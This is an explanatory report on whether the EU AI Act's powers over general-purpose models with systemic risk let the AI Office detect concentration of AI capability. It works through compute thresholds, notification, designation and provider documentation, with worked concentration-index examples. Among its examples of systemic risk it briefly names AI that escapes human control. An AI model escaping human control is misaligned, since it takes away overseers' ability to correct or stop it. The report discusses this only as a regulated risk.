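# Can the EU's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk detect concentration of AI capability?

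## What concentration of AI capability is, and what the AI Office was set up to do

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as in recruitment or medical devices. Chapter V covers the large models that many of these products run on, and the companies that develop those models. Only the European Commission may enforce that chapter, which it does through its AI Office.

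AI capability is concentrated when few actors hold, control or can use the most capable AI. This is market concentration if those actors are companies, and state concentration if a government owns, directs or has privileged access to frontier models (the most capable of their day). The EU's legislators wrote Chapter V to manage risks from models, and it does not require anyone to measure concentration. But an authority that receives reports from the largest developers, and may question them and test their models, learns a good deal about the field, so it is reasonable to ask whether it would notice capability becoming concentrated.

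### The Act's basic terms

The terms below are those of *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

A **general-purpose AI model** is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many products. For example, the model behind a chatbot can help with homework, draft a letter to a landlord and answer a bank's customers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude a model that can only turn speech into text, even if its training took a great deal of computing power.

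A **provider** is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Similarly, a supermarket that sells biscuits from someone else's factory under its own label would be the provider of the biscuits. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, including through a free chatbot. The definition does not depend on who owns the provider or whose data centres it rents.

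**High-impact capabilities** are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever the most advanced models improve. Applied strictly, it requires someone to compare models with one another, and any study of concentration has to begin with the same comparison. In practice, the comparison can be skipped for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, because the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk.

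**Systemic risk** is a risk specific to AI models' high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on one another's products. For example, if a leading model helps criminals break into the software that hospitals use, that one capability endangers hospitals in every member state at once. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people, damage to their fundamental rights, and incidents with nuclear, chemical or biological materials. Concentration is not among them, though the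 list is only illustrative.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act for locating systemic risk in the capabilities of single frontier models. Financial regulators, who have used the concept of systemic risk for decades, focus on how institutions interact and how one failure sets off others. Concentration also depends on how actors stand in relation to one another, so even thorough tests of a single model cannot detect it.

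**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying 2.5 by 1.3 is one such operation. A home computer doing a trillion per second would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10^25. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission counts the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Exploratory research does not count if its only result is what the staff learned. The figure therefore describes one model and can badly understate the computing power the developer controls.

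### The AI Office and its calendar

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and its legal powers are the Commission's own. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set it up. Most of the tasks in the decision serve the AI Act: developing ways to evaluate models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches. Article 2 adds further tasks, including to "monitor the evolution of AI markets and technologies". This is the closest the Office has to a mandate for monitoring concentration, but it is a weak one, because the decision attaches no power to demand information to this task and leaves the functions of other Commission departments, including competition, unchanged.

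According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Office employs more than 125 people, including economists, in six units, none of which has "markets" or "competition" in its name. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counts 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office.

Providers' duties under Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission had no enforcement powers. It held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers supplied information and the Office pressed them to improve their practices.

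In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning products and uses in sensitive areas. These rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

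The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months later, in December 2026, it still describes dialogue as its "first tool of choice". The Office has therefore learned much of what it knows from providers that chose to cooperate.

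### Four questions inside one

"Is AI capability concentrated?" is too coarse a question to answer. It breaks into four, and each needs different evidence.

1. **Who has the most capable models, and by what margin?** A field with one leader a year ahead differs sharply from a field with one leader a week ahead, though both have a single leader.
2. **Who owns and directs the developers and their computing power?** Five developers that answer to one shareholder, or that all rent from one cloud company, are less independent than the count suggests.
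3. **Who gets access, and on what terms?** Anthropic, a US developer, offered access to its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Agence Europe reported. An offer of that kind leaves the choice of who may use a model with its developer.
4. **Which governments hold or direct frontier models?** A government might own a laboratory, give orders to a private one, or receive a version that nobody else can buy.

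AI capability can be concentrated in one of these senses but not in another. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download spreads access widely, but very few organizations may still control the chips needed to train the next one. A government could also direct a developer with a tiny share of the commercial market.

### Why people worry, and the case for few developers

One worry is that when many services come to rely on one model, they can all fail together. Hacker and colleagues call this a "monoculture effect", in which "a single point of failure can lead to widespread, synchronized disruption". Their example is a leading language model with a systematic bias. If employers use it to sift applicants, lenders to assess borrowers and platforms to moderate posts, the same error appears in all three places at once. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may also be rejected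 by the next, because its software makes the same mistake.

A separate worry is about power, and would remain even if the models never failed. Whoever controls the few models that everyone needs can raise the price, cut off a rival or decide which uses to allow. A government with sole access to a very capable model would gain an advantage over other states and over its own citizens and courts. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for providers also mentions concentration of power.

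The opposing view is that a few well-supervised developers may be safer than many. If frontier models can do serious harm, each additional developer is another company that thieves could steal a model from and whose managers may cut corners. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 2% chance of a grave failure per year. With five developers, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With thirty, it is about 45%. Each developer would also get less supervision as the number grows. The AI Office's 40 safety staff could provide eight people for each of five developers, but little more than one for each of thirty.

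Diversity may also be less useful than it seems. Hacker and colleagues point out that models trained on similar data or built to similar designs can fail together, so thirty developers do not necessarily provide thirty independent chances of getting something right.

The case for having few developers is weakest in its assumption that they will be "well-supervised". A few very rich companies on which a whole economy depends are harder to fine or shut down than many replaceable ones. The calculation above also leaves out the size of each failure, which grows with the number of people who rely on the model that fails. It seems clear that this view depends on detection even more than the opposing worry does, because it accepts a handful of developers only if a regulator watches them, and the regulator can't do that without knowing who they are and what they hold.

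### Putting a number on it

Competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The method is to take each actor's percentage share, square it and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal actors score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

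The formula is simple, but it doesn't specify which quantity to divide into shares. The table measures four imaginary developers in three ways. Its last column converts their test scores (90, 88, 85 and 80 points) into shares of the total.

| Developer | Share of EU sales (%) | Share of training compute (%) | Share of test points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 26.2 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 25.7 |
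| C | 15 | 25 | 24.8 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 23.3 |
| **HHI** | **3,650** | **2,650** | **about 2,505** |
| **Equivalent number of equal actors** | **2.7** | **3.8** | **4.0** |

Measured by sales, this field has fewer than three effective competitors, but measured by test points it is almost perfectly even. The last column is close to meaningless because capability, unlike sales or compute, doesn't add up to a total. Two models that score 45 are not equivalent to one that scores 90. The index also depends on which task is measured. If only A's model could carry out some valuable task, such as finding a certain class of flaw in bank software, A's share of that ability would be 100% and the index would be 10,000, even though the models were the same. For capability, the gap between the leader and the next developer on each task is more informative than any index.

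Missing developers also distort the index, and without knowing who is missing, nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. If the compute column left out a fifth developer with as much compute as the other four together, the four developers' shares would halve and the true index would be 2,650 ÷ 4 + 50², or about 3,160. If the missing developer held only a tenth of the new total, the true index would be about 2,250, which is lower than the reported 2,650.

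### What it takes to detect concentration

Detecting concentration means noticing it from evidence while there is still time to respond. This requires comparable data from all the main actors, collected repeatedly and early enough, and available to someone who is allowed to use it for this purpose.

Comparability requires more precise estimates of training compute than the European Commission asks for. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30%, which is sensible for deciding whether a model is large. But within that margin, two providers that report the same figure could differ in actual compute by a factor of nearly two, which is enough to hide a real lead. Coverage also matters, as the missing fifth developer shows.

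Measuring concentration repeatedly shows whether it is rising or falling. An index of 3,000 indicates a rise if it was 2,000 a year earlier, but a fall if it was 4,000. The Office cannot start a complete series until providers of older models comply fully, which they need not do until August 2027. Evidence that arrives after a merger has closed, or after a government has taken control of a laboratory, is useful only as a historical record.

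Permission is the condition that people most easily forget. An official may hold the right document and still be barred from using it to study the market. The confidentiality rules of Article 78 apply to the information the Office receives from providers. The Omnibus is stricter for AI systems, as distinct from models. Under its new Article 75a(8), the Office may use the information it collects under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act. How much such a limit would allow is debatable. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that the Act's aims include protecting democracy and the rule of law, and studying a dangerous concentration of power could plausibly serve those aims. Passing the same information to officials who review mergers would be much harder to justify on that ground.

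## Which models are covered: the compute threshold and individual designation

Only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess those models for systemic risk, report serious incidents and meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI Office therefore learns far more about these providers than about other developers, and what it knows about the field depends on which models are classified as systemic-risk models.

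Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model individually if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### Notification

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model reaches the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The two weeks can therefore begin long before the model exists.

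Developers plan large training runs and reserve computing power well in advance, so they know roughly how big a run will be. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins, and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, since later training may push the model above it.

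Suppose that on 1 March a developer decides on a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, to start in April. The notification is due by 15 March, although customers may not see the model until the autumn. This timing is the procedure's most useful feature for detecting concentration, because officials learn of a large investment in capability before it produces results. But they learn only of a plan, and the run may fail or the model may fall short of the developer's expectations. In principle, a developer that never intends to place the model on the EU market does not have to notify.

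The notification can be very short. The Commission asks for the compute figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. It does not ask who owns the chips, how much computing power the provider has left for other work, or who will get to use the model.

The Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025, a year before it could demand information or impose fines. It expected providers already training or planning a systemic-risk model for release after that date to notify it within two weeks. If they did, the Office has held compute figures for some frontier models since mid-August 2025.

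### Arguing that a model does not belong

When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model, it may also argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, since systemic risk by definition comes from high-impact capabilities. The Commission wants providers to support this argument with test results, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, its training data, the tools it is likely to use and anything else that affects its capabilities.

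Officials then decide whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. They also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider can rebut the presumption more easily at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 8 × 10^25. Safety measures don't count towards a rebuttal, because the provider still has to maintain them. For example, a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent stays in the class even if good filters stop it from doing so.

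The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. They end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts those arguments. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft of its decision and give it access to the file.

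To assess a rebuttal, officials have to know what the best models can do and how far behind this one is, a comparison the compute threshold alone doesn't require. Only a provider that considers its model behind has a reason to send such evidence. Concentration of capability depends on the gap between the leader and the followers, but the Commission could end up with detailed files on the followers and, at this stage, little more than a compute figure for the leader.

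Because the standard rises with the best models, an argument that would have failed in 2025 might succeed in 2027. It is less clear how a model leaves the class once newer ones have overtaken it. Article 52 gives a right to request reassessment only to providers whose models the European Commission designated individually. For models that entered through the compute threshold, the Commission says only that its decisions on a provider's arguments may set conditions for a future reassessment. Without a regular way out, former frontier models will accumulate in the class, so the number of models in it would rise even if the number of developers at the frontier were falling.

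### Counting the operations

The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute and describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run, in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the fraction of that speed they achieve. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% of peak speed, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 of these chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

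The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training data. The factor of six arises because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model. The formula suits "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token.

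Take two models, each trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens.

| Parameters | Calculation | Training compute | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^11 | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 10^11 | 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

The smaller model is only 10% below the threshold, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. The formula here also covers only the main training run. If fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data added slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, the provider would have to notify the Commission.

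Providers need not count all the computing power that a model benefits from. They may leave out testing, training auxiliary models that grade the main model's answers, and generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain. The most important exclusion is for distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent" and need not count the computing power used to train the parent.

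The effect can be large. Suppose a developer uses the larger model from the table, the parent, to write 10^13 tokens of private training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a small model of 3 × 10^10 parameters on the text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. This total excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent, although much of the small model's ability comes from the parent. The Office knows about the parent anyway if it is also on the EU market, but may not learn of either model if the developer keeps the parent to itself.

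The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same main training run as one model, whatever names the provider sells them under. It chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody has found a good boundary between a small update and a new model. A developer that sells ten versions of one enormous model therefore counts as having one model, fewer than a developer that trains five modest ones. Because versions count as the same model, a much-improved version released today may still have until August 2027 to comply if the original was on the market before August 2025.

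### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt models that others have developed, as a bank might by training one further on its own contracts. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model in the table, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

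Developers often keep their compute figures secret. A modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Oddly, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the larger model becomes a provider only if it cannot work out the original figure.

Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model with enough compute to exceed the threshold for modifications takes on the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission. In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications met this threshold, but it expected more to do so as companies used more compute to modify models.

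The rule makes the number of providers hard to interpret. If a hundred companies lightly adapt one downloadable model, the Office's records contain a single provider. That is the right count of companies that can train such a model, but it omits the hundred others that hold a capable model. Conversely, if two other companies heavily modify a model, the original and the two modified versions count as three models from three providers, although all three descend from one training run and may share its faults.

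### Why the threshold does not rank developers

The threshold divides models into two groups but doesn't rank the models within each group. Officials could try to rank the notified models by training compute, using the figures in the notifications, but that ranking can differ a good deal from a ranking by capability.

The legislators knew that compute was an imperfect measure of what a model can do. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations". It calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks. The Commission can make both changes without a new law.

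*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so developers can reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the compute they needed a year earlier. On that estimate, if one developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP with last year's methods and another uses 10^25 with this year's, their models would be about equally capable, but a ranking by compute would put the first developer far ahead. If the second developer used 2 × 10^25, it would have the better model with a third of the compute. The estimate is also an average for the whole field, so it doesn't show how much better some developers' methods are than others', which a ranking would need to take into account.

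Over two years, a sixfold annual gain compounds to a factor of 36, so a level of ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would have taken about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in August 2026. Developers can therefore build models as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2024 without notifying anyone. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models of the day, which have also improved, and this limits the loophole.

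The frontier is closer to the threshold than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Anthropic knows its own training runs, so this is good evidence about Claude and weaker evidence about its rivals. If the same is true of other companies, some of the best models and some ordinary ones are within a factor of ten of each other in compute. The figures that providers send to the Commission are also more useful because outside estimates are evidently unreliable.

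In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice published a statement alongside it. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, since 15 providers could in principle account for a few hundred models, but the experts were concerned that the threshold would cover many models far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly, explore thresholds based on capability, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

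Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove most of the 2026 Claude models from the presumption, including some that were the best available. It would also make concentration harder to measure, because knowing how far ahead the leaders are requires data on the followers too. A supervisor with limited staff has good reason to want a short list of leaders, but the long list that the drafters feared would be more useful for measuring concentration, provided that someone recorded more than the models' names.

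In a hypothetical case, four providers each notify five systemic-risk models, but one provider accounts for 70% of the compute used for all twenty.

| Provider | Models notified | Share of models (%) | Share of training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| **HHI** | | **2,500** | **5,200** |
| **Equivalent number of equal actors** | | **4.0** | **1.9** |

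The field is as concentrated as one with four equal competitors when measured by number of models, but as one with fewer than two when measured by compute. A reader with only a list of the models' names could calculate only the first concentration figure, 2,500. Officials who hold the notifications could also calculate the second, 5,200, because each notification includes the model's compute.

The permitted error makes the second figure rough but still useful. If A overstated its compute by as much as the 30% margin allows while the others understated theirs, A's true share would be about 56% and the index about 3,750. If the errors ran the other way, the index would be about 6,700. Even the lower figure is well above 2,500, so errors within the margin could not make this field look even. The calculation does not show whether A's compute has produced any gain in capability.

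### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission can correct the threshold's mistakes by designating individual models. It can designate a model that a provider should have notified but did not. The extra duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

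The provider of a model designated on the basis of its capabilities or impact may ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then, such as the appearance of much stronger models. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The alert is a useful safeguard because notification relies on providers to estimate their own compute honestly, and because an expert who works with these models may notice one that is far more capable than its compute would suggest. Under Article 52, the Commission "may" designate a model after an alert, but it does not have to.

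To act on its own initiative, the Commission must follow the frontier of AI development closely, and the Code's drafters doubted that it could. They wrote in 2025 that constant urgent deadlines at the Office left nobody with the job of scanning the frontier, and they recommended a foresight unit. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A whistleblower could be the quickest way for the Office to learn of a model that a provider has not disclosed.

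When it considers a designation on capability or impact, the Commission has to take seven criteria into account. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the relevant annex from a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, gives them as follows:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as the estimated cost, time or energy consumption of training;
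- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
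- the number of registered end-users.

Only the last two criteria concern the market, and they are the closest that classification comes to addressing concentration. All seven describe a single model, and none covers the size of the company behind it, its owners or its other models.

### Does reach measure market share?

The figure of 10,000 business users is a fixed number rather than a share of the market, so it does not measure market power. The EU has tens of millions of businesses, and 10,000 is well under one in a thousand of them.

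Suppose that four providers each offer one model, with 2,000,000, 400,000, 20,000 and 10,000 registered business users. All four models pass the test. The largest has 82% of the users, the smallest has 0.4%, and the HHI is about 7,050. If the same 2,430,000 users were divided equally, the HHI would be 2,500 and all four models would still pass, so the test does not distinguish a near-monopoly from an evenly divided market.

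The unit is also crude, because a bank with 50,000 employees who use a model all day counts once, the same as a florist with an unused free account. Businesses that use the model through another company's software may not be registered with its provider at all. The user counts behind the test would be far more useful than the test itself. If the Commission asked every provider for its number of business users and end-users, on the same date and with the same definition of an active user, it could easily calculate each provider's share of users. The standard notification doesn't include those counts.

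Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bases its systemic-risk duties on reach rather than compute. The duties begin when a platform has 45 million monthly active users in the EU. This threshold is also a fixed number, but it equals roughly a tenth of the EU's population and counts people who actually use the service, so no platform could reach it unnoticed. Hacker and colleagues argue that a compute threshold, by contrast, may miss smaller AI systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while catching compute-heavy models that hardly anyone relies on. The reach criteria in Annex XIII could partly correct this. If most of Europe's hospitals came to depend on one modest model, the Commission could consider designating it because of its impact. However, Hacker and colleagues consider that even these criteria remain tied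 to a definition of systemic risk that covers only the most advanced models.

### The case of ESM3

It is unsettled how far the Commission's power of designation extends to biological models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission could designate ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to look for new medicines. Qureshi and colleagues worry that it could also help someone design a biological weapon, and judge that it could ease four of the seven steps in such an attack. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that researchers disagree about how much such tools add to the danger.

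Their legal argument starts from the Commission's freedom to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. They put ESM3 at about 10^24 FLOP, so its compute alone does not rule out designation. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind, and published research describes ESM3 as at the frontier of protein design.

However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models. In its guidelines, it normally expects such a model to have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train and to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3, by contrast, generates proteins. The guidelines' example of a model too narrow to qualify is one that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only simulate weather or physical systems.

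Qureshi and colleagues reply that the guidelines are not binding and that recital 98 of the Act supports a broader reading. Under it, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. The argument is reasonable, but they do not claim that it has prevailed, and they conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They propose that the Commission revise its guidelines or that legislators allow the designation of models that are not general-purpose.

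They also give the wrong compute figure for the smallest ESM3, which they say EvolutionaryScale trained on 771 billion tokens. Their figure is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission's formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21, which is some 165 times less. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. The correction weakens the case considerably, because the smallest version is the one that anybody can download and that most concerns them, and it falls short even of the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models. The largest version is a better candidate, but users can reach it only through the company's own service, which has safety filters.

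Qureshi and colleagues write about weapons, but the same gap affects concentration of capability. If one company had the only model in the world that could design a certain class of drug, that capability would be completely concentrated. The Commission still could not designate the model unless it first accepted that skill within one science can make a model general-purpose.

### The public list and the position in December 2026

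Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no deadline and does not specify what the list should contain besides the models. With a bare list of names, outsiders could count the models and, with a little work, the providers, and could compare successive versions to see what had been added. They could not calculate the more revealing figures in the examples above, which require data on compute, users or test results.

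It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has published this list or designated any model individually. The Commission's undated FAQ gives the threshold as 10^25, and it is also unconfirmed whether this has changed since. The Commission has advice on alternatives from its science service, the JRC (2025), which coordinated a worldwide pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six reports on how to classify models, one of them about compute thresholds. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had moved the rules on designation criteria down its list of work for the year, according to an internal document.

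The Office nevertheless has a working idea of which providers have models with systemic risk. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received further questions about their additional duties. The Office must have decided which providers these were before it sent the questions.

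## What providers must document and report

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, but normally gives it to the AI Office only on request. Signatories of the Code of Practice that provide systemic-risk models also send the Office, without being asked, a Safety and Security Framework describing how the company assesses and limits risk, and a Model Report for each model. These reports contain most of what the Office can learn about concentration without requesting information.

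### What arrives unprompted

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, lists the deadlines. A signatory has to approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. A developer that notified the Commission on 15 March would have to approve its Framework by 12 April and hand it over within about a week, possibly months before the model's release.

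The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the signatory must immediately send its reasons for accepting the risks and a description of any important technical changes.

All providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed the Code. Signatories have two days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Breaches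 include the theft of a model, so an incident report could be the first sign that another group has gained its capabilities. The reports also identify the victims, so if one fault hits many organizations at once, officials can begin to see how many of them depend on the same model.

For ten years, signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and what they know about how others build the model into AI systems, in case the Office asks for them. They must keep track of their key decisions about risk, but need not compile that record until the Office requests it.

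### The technical documentation

Article 53 requires all providers to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Annex XI lists what the documentation for the authorities must contain, and Annex XII lists what must go to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. The second part of Annex XI applies only to systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* shows how the Code turns these rules into practical steps. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so the Office loses little information about frontier models.

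Signatories can record everything in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has these fields:

| Part of the form | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its legal name; the model's name and public versions; evidence of authenticity; dates of first release and EU release; any earlier models that it modified to make this one |
| Design | Architecture; main design specifications; types and maximum sizes of input and output; number of parameters |
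| Distribution | Channels and the level of access each gives; licence; other assets on offer, such as training code |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or restricted uses; suitable types of AI system; for downstream providers only, the hardware, software and technical means they need |
| Training process | Main steps and techniques; reasons for the key design choices |
| Data | Type; origin; methods of obtaining and selecting it; quantity; scope; cleaning and processing; checks for unsuitable sources and for bias |
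| Compute and energy | Training time; training compute; energy used for training; compute needed to run a benchmark task; methods of measurement |

The Office is entitled to more detailed information than anyone else outside the company. It can see training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities can see only the order of magnitude and downstream providers get no compute figure.

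Providers report training time in both calendar days and chip-days, broken down by type of chip. Dividing chip-days by calendar days gives the average number of chips used. For example, a run that took 90 days and 300,000 chip-days on Nvidia's H100 used about 3,300 of these chips on average. The provider had at least this much computing power, and may have had other chips serving customers or training other models.

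Officials can use the same figures to check the provider's honesty. At half their peak speed, the chips in this example would have performed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A provider that reported 2.4 × 10^25 would be claiming that the chips ran at 94% of peak, and officials would have good reason to ask how. The check is rough because providers need to report chip-days to only one significant figure.

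The data section could reveal a model that is not covered by the compute rules. Providers must describe the models they used to generate synthetic training data, so if a developer trained a small model on the output of a powerful unreleased one, the small model's documentation should mention the powerful model. However, the recommended length for the whole answer is 300 words, so a provider could give only a vague description.

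A provider that cannot estimate its energy use because a hardware or computing supplier withholds information may enter "N/A", but should state what information is missing. This answer would suggest that the provider depends on someone else's data centre, though the provider need not name the supplier.

The Office can obtain the form's contents only if it states a legal basis and purpose, and only if it strictly needs the information for its tasks under the Act.

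### What a Framework reveals

For each main risk, a signatory defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model in the second tier for cyberattacks can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single instruction.

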